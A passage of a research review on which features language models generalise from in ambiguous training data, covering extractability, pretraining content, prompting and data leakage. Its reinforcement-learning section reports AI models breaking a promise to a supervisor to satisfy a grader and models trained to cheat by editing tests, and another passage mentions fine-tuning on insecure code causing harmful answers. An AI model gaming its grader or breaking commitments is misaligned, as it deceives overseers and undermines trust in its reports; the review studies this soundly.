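The correlations with relative extractability are negative, as Lovering and colleagues predicted. The easier the target feature is to extract compared with the surface feature, the less disambiguating data a model needs. When the target feature was the easier one, T5 did not rely on the surface feature even when the training data contained no disambiguating examples.

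For most of the models, though, most of the ratio's predictive power comes from the surface feature. With RoBERTa, the surface feature's description length alone predicts the threshold almost as well as the ratio does. This may be because the chosen datasets varied the target features much less. For BERT, the surface features ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits and the target features only from 93 to 443, which left much less room for the target features to affect the threshold. The results give stronger support to the claim that models keep relying on easy surface features than to the claim that making a linguistic feature easier would lower the threshold.

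The correlations also do not show that extractability matters more for BERT than for T5. With 20 datasets, BERT's correlation of -0.82 is compatible with true values from roughly -0.59 to -0.93, and T5's correlation of -0.67 with values from roughly -0.32 to -0.86. The datasets cover three grammatical phenomena between them, so they are not independent tests. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve, BERT's correlation weakened to -0.64, T5's strengthened to -0.81, and the GloVe model's disappeared.

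Another difficulty is that the two quantities overlap. Lovering and colleagues often lacked English sentences with only the target feature, so they measured the target's description length by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the surface feature. Sentences with only the surface feature are also the kind of disambiguating example whose rate they varied. The correlation therefore partly shows that a model that learns quickly from these sentences on their own also learns quickly from them in a mixture, which is less surprising than a link between a model's internal representations and its later choices. With number sequences, however, they could also measure the target using examples with only that feature, and both methods put the features in the same order of difficulty.

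### Giving up one rule without adopting the other

A disambiguating example has either the surface feature without the target feature (label 0) or the target feature without the surface feature (label 1). MSGS uses both kinds. Lovering and colleagues used only the first, which they argue is realistic because real datasets nearly always include some examples with the surface feature alone.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) varied the two kinds of disambiguating example separately in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*. They point out that surface-only examples are usually much easier to produce. In natural language inference, a template can generate any number of sentence pairs that share most of their words although neither sentence follows from the other. Pairs in which one sentence follows from the other but they share no words probably have to be written by hand.

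The distinction matters because a model can stop relying on the surface feature in several ways. The table shows which test items each of six simple rules gets right.

| Rule | Both features | Neither feature | Surface only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if the surface feature is present | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always answer 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always answer 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
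| Answer 1 only if both features are present | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Answer 1 if either feature is present | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Answer 1 if the target feature is present | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Three of these rules get every surface-only example right, and one of the three does not use the target feature. An experimenter who adds surface-only examples and then tests on more of them will see a large improvement whichever of the three the model has learned.

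Jha and colleagues used the same kind of number sequences and the same four target features as the later study by Lovering and colleagues. They started from 200,000 ambiguous sequences and added between 0 and 100,000 of each kind of counterexample, in 100 combinations. They trained 1,191 networks, about three per combination for each target feature. The test sequences used numbers that did not occur in training, so a network could not pass by memorising particular pairs.

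In a regression over all the runs, adding surface-only examples clearly improved accuracy on surface-only test items but had no significant effect on target-only items. Adding target-only examples improved accuracy on target-only items and slightly reduced it on surface-only ones.

The reduction came from the lower amounts. Up to about 2,000 added target-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on target-only items and items with both features, but stayed flat or fell on surface-only items and items with neither. This corresponds to a move from the surface rule towards "always answer 1" in the table above. A network that used the target feature would also have improved on surface-only items. As a check, Jha and colleagues compared how often the networks answered 1 to items with both features and to surface-only items, which differ only in the target feature. The difference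 between the two rates did not grow until counterexamples made up more than about 1% of the training data. Above that level, accuracy began to rise on all four kinds of item. Adding surface-only examples produced a similar but noisier pattern, with an initial move towards answering 0.

The networks probably didn't adopt these cruder rules outright. With 2,000 target-only sequences added, only about 2% of the training sequences without the number 2 have label 1, so "always answer 1" would get the other 98% wrong. Jha and colleagues call their reading of the averaged curves informal. They suggest that with around 1% of target-only examples, a network may learn patterns such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which help in training but fail on new sequences. They could not tell whether the number of added examples (2,000) or their share of the training data (1%) mattered, because they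 never changed the size of the original training set.

Harder target features made the problem worse. When the target was "two adjacent numbers are the same", networks trained on equal numbers of surface-only sequences and sequences with both features stopped relying on the number 2 but did not properly adopt the target. With ten or fewer target-only sequences in training, no number of surface-only sequences improved the networks' accuracy on target-only items.

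These networks were small and had no pretraining, and Warstadt and colleagues note that all of the features resemble the surface features in their own study more than the linguistic ones. But the models with the least pretraining in that study did something similar with English, when they stopped relying on capitalisation without adopting the irregular-verb rule. The results also affect how to read the thresholds for English in Lovering and colleagues' study. A model could meet a threshold by requiring both features, because the threshold is the rate at which the model stops treating the surface feature as sufficient. That may be lower than the rate at which it would rely on the target feature alone.

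### The same test with reinforcement learning

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score, or reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review, and another model scored how positive the continuation was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't. Training prompts with the target feature also had a surface feature, and the researchers chose what share of prompts had only the surface feature.

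Across six tasks, the relative extractability of the target feature ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. With no disambiguating prompts in training, GPT-2 scored higher on surface-only and target-only test prompts when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. On the three tasks with the hardest target features to extract, GPT-2 needed the following rates of disambiguating prompts to do well on surface-only prompts.

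| Target feature | Surface feature | Relative extractability | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Prompt begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |

The order is the one the hypothesis predicts, although the last two extractability values are close enough that measurement error could reverse them.

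Success on target-only prompts was much less consistent. More surface-only training data helped in the rating task, but in most other tasks GPT-2 did not learn what to do when the target feature appeared alone. In the task with the even number of spaces, high rates of surface-only data also caused a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which corresponds to "always answer 0" in the table of rules. They discarded runs with low rewards on prompts that had neither feature, but that filter would not remove such a model, because negative text is the right response to those prompts.

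### What it means to prefer a feature

Warstadt et al. and Lovering et al. studied these questions at the same time but explained the role of pretraining differently. Warstadt et al. conclude that pretraining contributes to a linguistic bias mainly by teaching models which features matter, since models can represent linguistic features long before they prefer them.

Lovering and colleagues' explanation doesn't require this additional lesson. Pretraining makes linguistic features easier to extract, and models use them more often as they become closer to surface features in ease of extraction. Lovering and colleagues propose that a feature is "sufficiently" encoded when it is as available to the model as surface features are.

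Warstadt and colleagues' main evidence for a separate preference is that models pass the control tasks and still follow the surface feature on ambiguous data. But the controls don't measure how quickly a model learns a feature. A model would easily pass the controls for both features in the invented example above, although one takes two and a half times as many bits as the other. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, BERT and T5 scored above 99% on every target feature in isolation, yet their threshold rates varied widely. Passing both controls therefore doesn't show whether a model follows "the" because it treats "the" as more relevant or because it learns "the" faster.

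The correlations don't refute Warstadt and colleagues either. Lovering and colleagues compared different pairs of features within the same model, whereas Warstadt and colleagues' claim concerns the same pair in models with different amounts of pretraining. Lovering and colleagues' measure could also reflect the preference they hope to explain. They trained the whole network to calculate description length, so a model that had learned in pretraining to attend to main verbs might learn a main-verb task faster.

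If so, the disagreement is partly about words, since "learned preference" and "high extractability" would both name the same fast learning. The two differ only if two models can learn each feature equally fast in isolation and still choose differently when both features fit the labels.

Warstadt and colleagues have released their twelve pretrained models, and MSGS includes a control task for every feature. Someone could calculate description lengths on those tasks, once with the network's weights fixed and once with all of them trainable, and compare the lengths with the inoculation each model needs. If relative extractability explains the preference, models with the same ratio of description lengths for a pair of features should need about the same inoculation, regardless of how much pretraining they had. If pretraining also teaches models which features matter, those with more of it should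 need less inoculation even when the ratios match.

Such a comparison would have to distinguish a feature the model learns slowly from one it never learns well, because both have long descriptions. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose subtracting from the description length the bits that the fully trained model would still need to encode the same number of new labels. In the invented example, this removes about 12 bits from each total, leaving 112 for the easy feature and 297 for the hard one. They designed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one, which is close to the distinction in dispute here.

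Matching models in this way would still leave other differences between them. A stronger test would be to change a feature's extractability and check whether the threshold rate changes too. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown a causal relationship, and they suggest training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing before the ambiguous task. But parsing might also teach the model that grammar matters. One possible control is to give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on detecting the surface feature. If extractability determines the threshold rate, that copy should need more inoculation than the original model.

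### Experiments that intervene on feature use

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind outside language. They generated data from two hidden features and could amplify the signal of either one without changing how well it predicted the label. When both features were equally predictive, small networks relied more on the amplified one. With 64-fold amplification, they relied too heavily on a feature that predicted 85% of labels, at the expense of one that predicted 90%. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it. An image classifier behaved similarly when the team enlarged one of two coloured shapes. Making a feature easier to extract can therefore cause a network to use it. These results support the mechanism Lovering and colleagues propose, but do not show how much of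 pretraining's effect on language models comes from it.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed a linguistic feature's extractability and then measured its threshold rate, though several have intervened on the features a language model uses. *UNMASK* (2026) altered surface cues in the inputs of two classifiers trained on natural language inference. Both classifiers used cues based on shared words, which had the largest effects, shifting the predicted probability by 11 to 15 percentage points. Three other cues affected only one of the classifiers, BERT, so the training data alone did not determine which cues a model would use.

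Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, changed what a model learned to rely on while leaving its existing representations in place. They used a dataset of insecure code in which every example also reflected a malicious persona. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a model once, found the main direction in which its weights had changed, then restarted from the original model and removed that direction from every update. The new model kept 98% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task and gave no harmful answers. A model can thus represent a property that always accompanies the task in training without coming to depend on it. This makes Warstadt and colleagues' distinction between representing and using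 a feature more plausible, but the researchers produced the separation by altering the weight updates, and ordinary pretraining may not produce it.

Tan and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the prompt. In their training data, every response was both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The pretrained model was the same with or without the instruction, so how extractable the two traits are after pretraining cannot by itself determine which one a model learns. Lovering and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis also includes the evidence available in fine-tuning, which the instruction changes by giving the model another explanation for the Spanish.

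## How the content of earlier training changes the preference

In Warstadt and colleagues' comparison, larger pretraining sets contained both more words and more sentences that could teach a model about grammar, so their results cannot separate the two effects. To test whether the number of words itself matters, researchers have to vary the kind of text while holding the amount constant, or at least track both.

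### Large networks with and without pretraining

Pretrained networks are usually much bigger than the ones researchers train from scratch, so a preference for hierarchical rules might come from size alone. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested this with two similar pretrained models, T5 and BART, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART.

They fine-tuned the models on question formation and on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones. In the passive training examples, the object was always the second noun, so the hierarchical rule "move the object to the front" and the linear rule "move the second noun to the front" both worked. The rules differ on "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail". The hierarchical rule gives "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns", and the linear rule gives "My unicorns were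 annoyed by her walruses". The table shows how often each model moved the right word on such test sentences.

| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | n/a | 100% | n/a |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | n/a | 100% | n/a |
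| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the networks without pretraining moved the wrong word, they nearly always moved the one the linear rule picks, so they had learned that rule. But these networks had only one layer. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, the team replaced the large networks' weights with random ones and fine-tuned them for up to 500 passes through the data instead of 10. Their accuracy never rose above 50%, and they followed neither rule consistently; the hierarchical preference therefore came from pretraining.

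The preference could still have come from explicit examples, if the pretraining text contained statements next to the matching questions. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data and found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries. The linear rule gave the correct question for all 13. They estimated that mT5 had seen about two pairs that separate the rules among 3.78 billion English sentences, based on the frequency of these pairs and of relative clauses on subjects, and assuming that the two frequencies are independent.

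However, a model doesn't need a matching pair to learn where English puts its auxiliaries. A question on its own, such as "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?", shows the main auxiliary at the front and the other left in place. Such direct evidence made up 0.22% of Yang and colleagues' corpus, millions of times the share that Mueller and colleagues estimated for pairs. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a model might just choose the output that looks most like sentences it has read, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the models sometimes produced ungrammatical questions with the auxiliary in both places. That is a reasonable argument that the models weren't copying whole sentence patterns, but questions like the unicorn example could still have taught them which auxiliary comes first.

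### Child-directed speech, web text and Wikipedia

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, found that pretraining on 5 million words of transcribed speech to children did more than pretraining on about 10 million words of Wikipedia, so the number of words alone does not explain the effect. They pretrained T5-style networks on one or the other for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned each network five times on the ambiguous question-formation data. The table shows the average share of test questions that began with the correct auxiliary, for six of the eight network shapes they tried. The layer count is for each half of the network, the one that reads and the one that writes.

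| Layers in each half | Parameters | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 million | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 46 million | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 75 million | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 134 million | 70% | 48% |
| 8 (narrower) | 23 million | 62% | 7% |
| 8 (wider) | 268 million | 57% | 26% |

Child-directed speech led to higher accuracy in all eight network shapes. Mueller and Linzen then varied the amount of text for the 75-million-parameter network. To exceed 50% accuracy, the network needed 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia (which has a limited vocabulary and simpler sentences), or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. More Wikipedia text did not always raise accuracy, which fell from 46% after 10 million words to 27% after 100 million.

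Mueller and Linzen suggest that simpler text repeats the same words in more contexts and has short sentences whose structure is easier to work out. Their corpora differ in both respects at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters. Mixing the simple text with other text didn't help. Accuracy was 20% when the 5 million words of child-directed speech were added to 100 million words of Wikipedia, and 60% when they were added to web text, compared with 67% for web text alone. The child-directed speech made up only about 5% of the total. Mueller and Linzen propose giving a model the simple text first, which would test whether the problem is the order of the training text or the small share of it that is simple.

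The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The team pretrained for 130,000 steps on every corpus because that length gave the best results with child-directed speech. At 16 samples per step and up to 128 tokens per sample, that is at most 266 million tokens, enough for about 50 passes through the child-directed speech but fewer than three through 100 million words of Wikipedia. The networks pretrained on 1 billion words had batches eight times larger, so their improvement may come from more training as well as more text. The team pretrained only one network for each combination of corpus and network shape, so the five runs do not measure how much the results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

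However, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, cite other studies, by Yedetore and colleagues and by Padovani and colleagues, in which models trained on small amounts of child-directed speech did not learn the hierarchical rule.

How much pretraining text a model needs before it prefers a hierarchical rule also depends on the rule. After 100 million words of Wikipedia, the network that scored 27% on questions moved the correct noun in 98% of passives.

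The shape of the network matters even when the text stays the same. Mueller and Linzen compared public T5 models, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Deeper models did much better on questions and passives, and widening a model helped far less. In a regression of accuracy on the number of parameters, the slope was 0.70 for parameters added as extra layers, but only 0.25 and 0.13 for two ways of adding width. They suspect that a network builds up larger phrases in its higher layers and so needs enough layers to do this. The same deep networks with random weights did not show the preference, so depth seems to affect how well a network learns it from text.

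### Evidence in one language, test in another

Comparing corpora shows that content matters, but transcripts of parents talking to toddlers differ from Wikipedia in many ways. A more direct test holds the source and amount of text fixed and changes only how much evidence the text contains for the hierarchical rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this kind of test, and also examined whether evidence in one language affects the rule a model adopts in another.

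Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 to form questions in English but only to copy sentences in German. On German test sentences, mT5 nearly always put the main auxiliary at the front, though it also left the auxiliary in its original place. This hints that the rule might transfer from English to German, but mT5's pretraining included plenty of text in both languages, so it may have learned the German rule from German.

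Yamaguchi and colleagues used a parser to sort Wikipedia sentences in English, German, Russian and Japanese. Sentences with no noun between subject and verb and no embedded clause counted as ambiguous. Those with both an intervening noun and an embedded clause counted as disambiguating. The team then trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch in two stages:

1. The network made eight passes through 50 million tokens of the first language. In one version all the sentences were ambiguous, and in the other half of them were disambiguating.
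2. The network made eight passes through 50 million tokens of English, all ambiguous. The team froze its main layers, so that only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input) could change.

The test measured subject-verb agreement in English using pairs of sentences, such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and the same sentence with "plays". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The main test set, CLAMS, has 50,400 such pairs written from templates. Both versions had the same English data in the second stage, so any difference between them must come from the first stage.

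The gains in the table are percentage points of accuracy on CLAMS, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns come from versions in which the two stages shared few or no tokens.

| First language | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Gain, all common tokens shared | Gain, 1,000 tokens shared | Gain, no tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
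| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.53 | 0.13 | -0.26 |

The English row is the most relevant to the question of quantity. Both versions had the same number of tokens from the same source, and networks trained on the one with more evidence did better, so at least part of the benefit of text comes from what it contains. But sentences in the English corpora with evidence are also about four words longer on average, and their subjects are more than twice as far from their verbs, so the networks may have gained from practice with long sentences in general. The design also doesn't show whether the intervening nouns (mostly direct evidence) or the embedded clauses (indirect evidence) helped more.

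The gain is also small for so much evidence. Half of the first-stage sentences were disambiguating, compared with at most 1% in MSGS, yet the English-to-English networks reached only 61.5%. The final score doesn't show whether the networks learned the rule weakly in the first stage or became worse at applying it during the ambiguous stage.

Scores this close to 50% are hard to interpret. When the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, the linear rule also gives the right verb. If half the test pairs are like this, a model that always follows the linear rule scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. Separate scores for pairs in which the two nouns differ in number would show whether the model is following the linear rule or guessing.

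#### The role of shared vocabulary

To remove the vocabulary overlap, the team replaced every token that occurs in both stages with a new one in the second stage. When both stages were in English, the network then had to learn what looked like a new language with exactly the same grammar, but the gain still almost disappeared. Averaged over all four languages, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

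Sharing 1,000 tokens was enough to restore the gain from English, though only late in the second stage. Those tokens are common ones that make up about 60% of the running English text, so they probably let the network recognise familiar sentence patterns and infer the new tokens from their positions.

Overlap doesn't fully explain the order of the languages. Common tokens make up about 73% of the Japanese text with evidence and 67% of the Russian, yet the gain from Russian was larger. Japanese has very few agreement constructions with an intervening noun, so it could provide little direct evidence for the tested rule. However, in the statistical analysis, only the gains from English and German were clearly above zero with full overlap, so the order of Russian and Japanese remains uncertain.

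Freezing the layers probably made shared vocabulary more important. It kept the ambiguous English data from overwriting what the layers had learned, but new tokens had to adapt to a fixed network. If the layers can change too, as in ordinary multilingual pretraining, they might adapt to new tokens and use the old rule, or they might lose it. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to such training or to larger models.

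Results on natural sentences were weaker. On 130 pairs from MultiBLiMP, a test set built from real text, English raised accuracy by 8.53 points, Japanese by 1.98 and Russian by 0.56, while German lowered it by 2.54. A change of 2.54 points is about three pairs, and only the gain from English was clearly above zero. The main evidence for transfer between different languages is therefore a gain of one or two points from German on template sentences.

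### Preferences from examples in the prompt

In all of these experiments, fine-tuning or further training changed the model's weights before the test. A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. When two rules fit those examples, which one the model follows depends on its earlier training and on the wording of the prompt.

Si and colleagues gave 16-example prompts to the original GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned version. In one prompt, every example with label 1 was a positive film review and every example with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, and the test included positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. Neither had a clear preference on toxic comments. The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as natural language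 inference and answering a question about a passage. On these tasks, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features, such as the words the two texts share, while the instruction-tuned version chose the feature that the dataset's own labels were based on.

Instruction tuning is a plausible reason, since it may have included similar tasks, but the two models also had different pretraining data. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) report in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* that the instruction-tuned model was built on one whose pretraining included a large amount of computer code.

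Si and colleagues then tried to overturn these preferences. They replaced half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones, an inoculation rate of 50%, and compared this with three changes in wording. The table shows how often the models followed the alternative feature (such as length or topic) when the prompt was meant to favour it, averaged over all datasets.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
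|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Half the examples disambiguating | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels that name the feature's values, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Eight examples that contradicted a rule brought the instruction-tuned model only to about even, though they would be enough for an ideal reasoner who was choosing between just two rules and expected few wrong labels. That result is an average, and the effect varied widely between features. In natural language inference, disambiguating examples raised the model's use of a government-or-fiction distinction from 28.7% to 66.0%, but barely changed its use of negation words, from 34.7% to 35.4%. Labels that named the genre worked far better than examples, raising use of the genre distinction to 95.5%. Si and colleagues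 suggest that prompting may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it already knows. If so, the number of disambiguating examples in a prompt measures something different from an inoculation rate in fine-tuning, where the same examples change the weights.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on the question-formation and tense tasks, with eight ambiguous examples in the prompt. Size alone did not predict which models followed the hierarchical rule. CodeLlama, a 34-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, clearly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions, and the GPT-3.5 model with code in its pretraining and no further tuning did better than the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Code is full of nested structures and references to things defined much earlier, so training on it might teach a model to track hierarchy.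 But the CodeLlama they tested also had instruction tuning, and the models trained on more code had no significant advantage on natural language inference.

The models' errors on questions reveal a third rule. Each test sentence had one negative auxiliary and one affirmative one, like "hasn't" and "has", and the models usually went wrong by moving the affirmative one, wherever it was. The examples in the prompt didn't support this rule, since half of their auxiliaries were negative. The main auxiliary is affirmative in half of the test sentences, so a model that always moved the affirmative auxiliary would score 50% and seem to have no preference.

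These models date from 2023 or earlier, and results for current ones could be quite different. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) reports experiments on models that accept images as well as text, using categories that could depend on either shape or colour. The models' preferences differed between pictures and written descriptions of objects. In the descriptions, the models favoured whichever property came first, so a preference measured in a prompt can depend on the order of two adjectives.

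### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also creates ambiguous data. An automated grader scores the model's output, and as long as it rewards what the developers want, "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" fit the training equally well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders want honesty. The documents for the other copy swap these preferences.

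In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version of o3 broke it 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average, although the trend was unclear on two of the four main tests. All of these results come from a single training run.

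The team also tested models from Redwood Research whose training had rewarded them for cheating on programming tasks by editing the tests. Such rewards work like disambiguating examples that favour the grader, because they conflict with what the developers apparently intended. In a test of one style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and the version trained to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the share of such rewards in training, so there is no equivalent of a threshold rate for this preference yet.

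## Disambiguating examples left in by accident

An inoculation rate is accurate only if the rest of the training set is ambiguous. Disambiguating examples left in by accident (trace leakage) add to the ones the experimenter puts in on purpose. With a leak of 0.05%, a training set with a stated inoculation rate of 0.1% has a true rate of 0.15%. At a stated rate of zero, a model may learn the linguistic rule from the leak, and the experimenter may mistake this for a preference the model already had. This error is most likely with models that have had a lot of pretraining, because they switch to linguistic features at the lowest inoculation rates.

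### Leaks in template sentences

When a program writes the sentences, the experimenter knows which features each sentence should have, but a word or name in the vocabulary can still add a feature by accident. Suppose the surface feature is the presence of "the", and every sentence includes a place name from a list of 200. If one of the names is "the Alps", then one in 200 of the sentences that should lack "the" will contain it. The sentences that should lack "the" make up half of the training set, so this one name creates an accidental inoculation rate of 0.25%, more than twice the lowest rate in the MSGS experiments.

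This kind of leak is easy to find, because a program can search every sentence for "the" and compare the result with the label. Mistakes in labelling the linguistic feature are harder to find. If the list of nouns includes "patient", the program that generates the sentences may write "Lincoln was patient" and label it as having no adjective. A check that uses the same word list will miss the error. This sentence would favour the surface rule, so leaks can push a model in either direction.

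Such mistakes do occur in template data. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark, consists of template-written pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, had to leave out six pairs whose two sentences were identical. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a different test set for words like "ever" because they had noticed problems with BLiMP's. Templates can also contain unplanned cues, such as the form of the first verb, that support a third rule without distinguishing between the two intended ones.

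### Leaks in natural text

Natural text has no plan to check against, so the experimenter has to parse it and write a filter that uses the parses to pick out the disambiguating sentences. Kuribayashi and Baldwin sorted their captions this way, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia text. The parser may attach a clause to the wrong noun, and the filter may miss some forms of disambiguating sentence.

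Yang and colleagues removed a sentence from their child-scale corpus if a relative clause modified its subject and it looked like a question. A sentence counted as a question if it had a final question mark, a question word, or an auxiliary verb among the first two words. The filter would miss "So tell me, is the boy that is in the corner smiling" if the transcriber had left out the question mark. Other sentences are hard to classify even with a perfect parse. Kuribayashi and Baldwin dropped captions with expressions like "family" and "pair of" because it is unclear whether these are singular or plural.

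A parser will probably misread a repeated sentence the same way each time, so one mistake can leave many copies of a disambiguating example in the data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates from a sample of 341 million parsed sentences, only 48% of the sentences were left.

Parser errors can also put ambiguous captions in the test set, which is meant to contain only disambiguating ones. Both rules choose the correct verb for an ambiguous caption, so a model that follows only the linear rule would still get it right. If 5% of the test captions were ambiguous, that model would score 5% instead of zero.

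### Filtered corpus training

Some researchers use filtering as the experiment itself. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) introduced filtered corpus training to test whether a model can learn a construction without direct evidence for it. Dai and colleagues, who rebuilt the experiment, describe the procedure:

1. Take a natural corpus. Patil and colleagues used about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia.
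2. Choose a grammatical phenomenon and write a filter for the sentences that count as direct evidence. Patil and colleagues covered 15 phenomena. Twelve of their filters use parses, and three look for particular words.
3. Remove every sentence that matches the filter, and train a model from scratch on the rest. The transformers in this study had about 67 million parameters.
4. Train the same kind of model on the full corpus.
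5. Compare how often the two models prefer the grammatical sentence in the BLiMP pairs for that phenomenon.

The difference in accuracy between the two models shows how much accuracy depended on the removed sentences. Dai and colleagues reported generally modest effects. Patil and colleagues concluded that language models can generalise from indirect evidence. Jumelet (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the method.

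Dai and colleagues also scored the published models trained on the full corpus. Accuracy was 33%, 47% and 53% on three of the 15 phenomena, where guessing gives 50%. Since accuracy on those three was already near or below chance, a small drop after filtering means little. The models did much better on most of the others, including 96% on sentences like "There aren't many lights", where "many" is possible but "all" is not.

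Three of the filters were also deliberately narrow. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns removed such phrases only if the noun appears in BLiMP. It kept "those products", for example, because "products" does not appear there. A model trained on the filtered data has seen plenty of direct evidence for the agreement rule, just not with the test words. Its success shows that it can extend the rule to new words, which is a weaker result than learning the rule without any examples.

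Whether a sentence counts as a leak therefore depends on how the study defines direct evidence. Yang and colleagues count a sentence as direct evidence if it supports the correct rule and contradicts the alternative. Dai and colleagues define direct evidence as whatever their filter matches, so any other sentence can count as indirect evidence. The two definitions classify "People like her don't often get themselves murdered" differently. Yang and colleagues count it as a leak because "themselves" refers to "people" rather than the nearer word "her". Dai and colleagues' corresponding filter requires a relative clause inside the subject, which this sentence lacks, so it would be indirect evidence in their study.

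### How much a filter misses

A filter's recall is the share of disambiguating sentences that it catches. Its precision is the share of the sentences it removes that really are disambiguating. If a filter removes a share F of the corpus, with precision P and recall R, then the share of disambiguating sentences it leaves behind is

$$\text{leak} = F \times P \times \frac{1-R}{R}$$

Suppose a filter removes 0.22% of the sentences in a corpus, as Yang and colleagues' question filter did, and all of them are disambiguating. If its recall is 90%, the disambiguating sentences it misses make up about 0.024% of the corpus, or about 2,400 sentences in a corpus of 10 million. That share is only about a quarter of the lowest inoculation rate in MSGS, but the MSGS rate corresponded to just ten sentences. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

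| Assumed recall | Leak if every removed sentence is disambiguating | Sentences in 10 million | Sentences if only half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.094% | 9,400 | 4,700 |
| 90% | 0.024% | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 99% | 0.002% | 220 | 110 |

Recall is hard to measure precisely because disambiguating sentences are rare. One way to estimate it is to run the filter on text that linguists have already parsed by hand, but at a rate of 0.22%, 10,000 such sentences would contain only about 22 disambiguating ones. If the filter caught 20 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, nearly the whole range in the table.

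#### What an inspection can rule out

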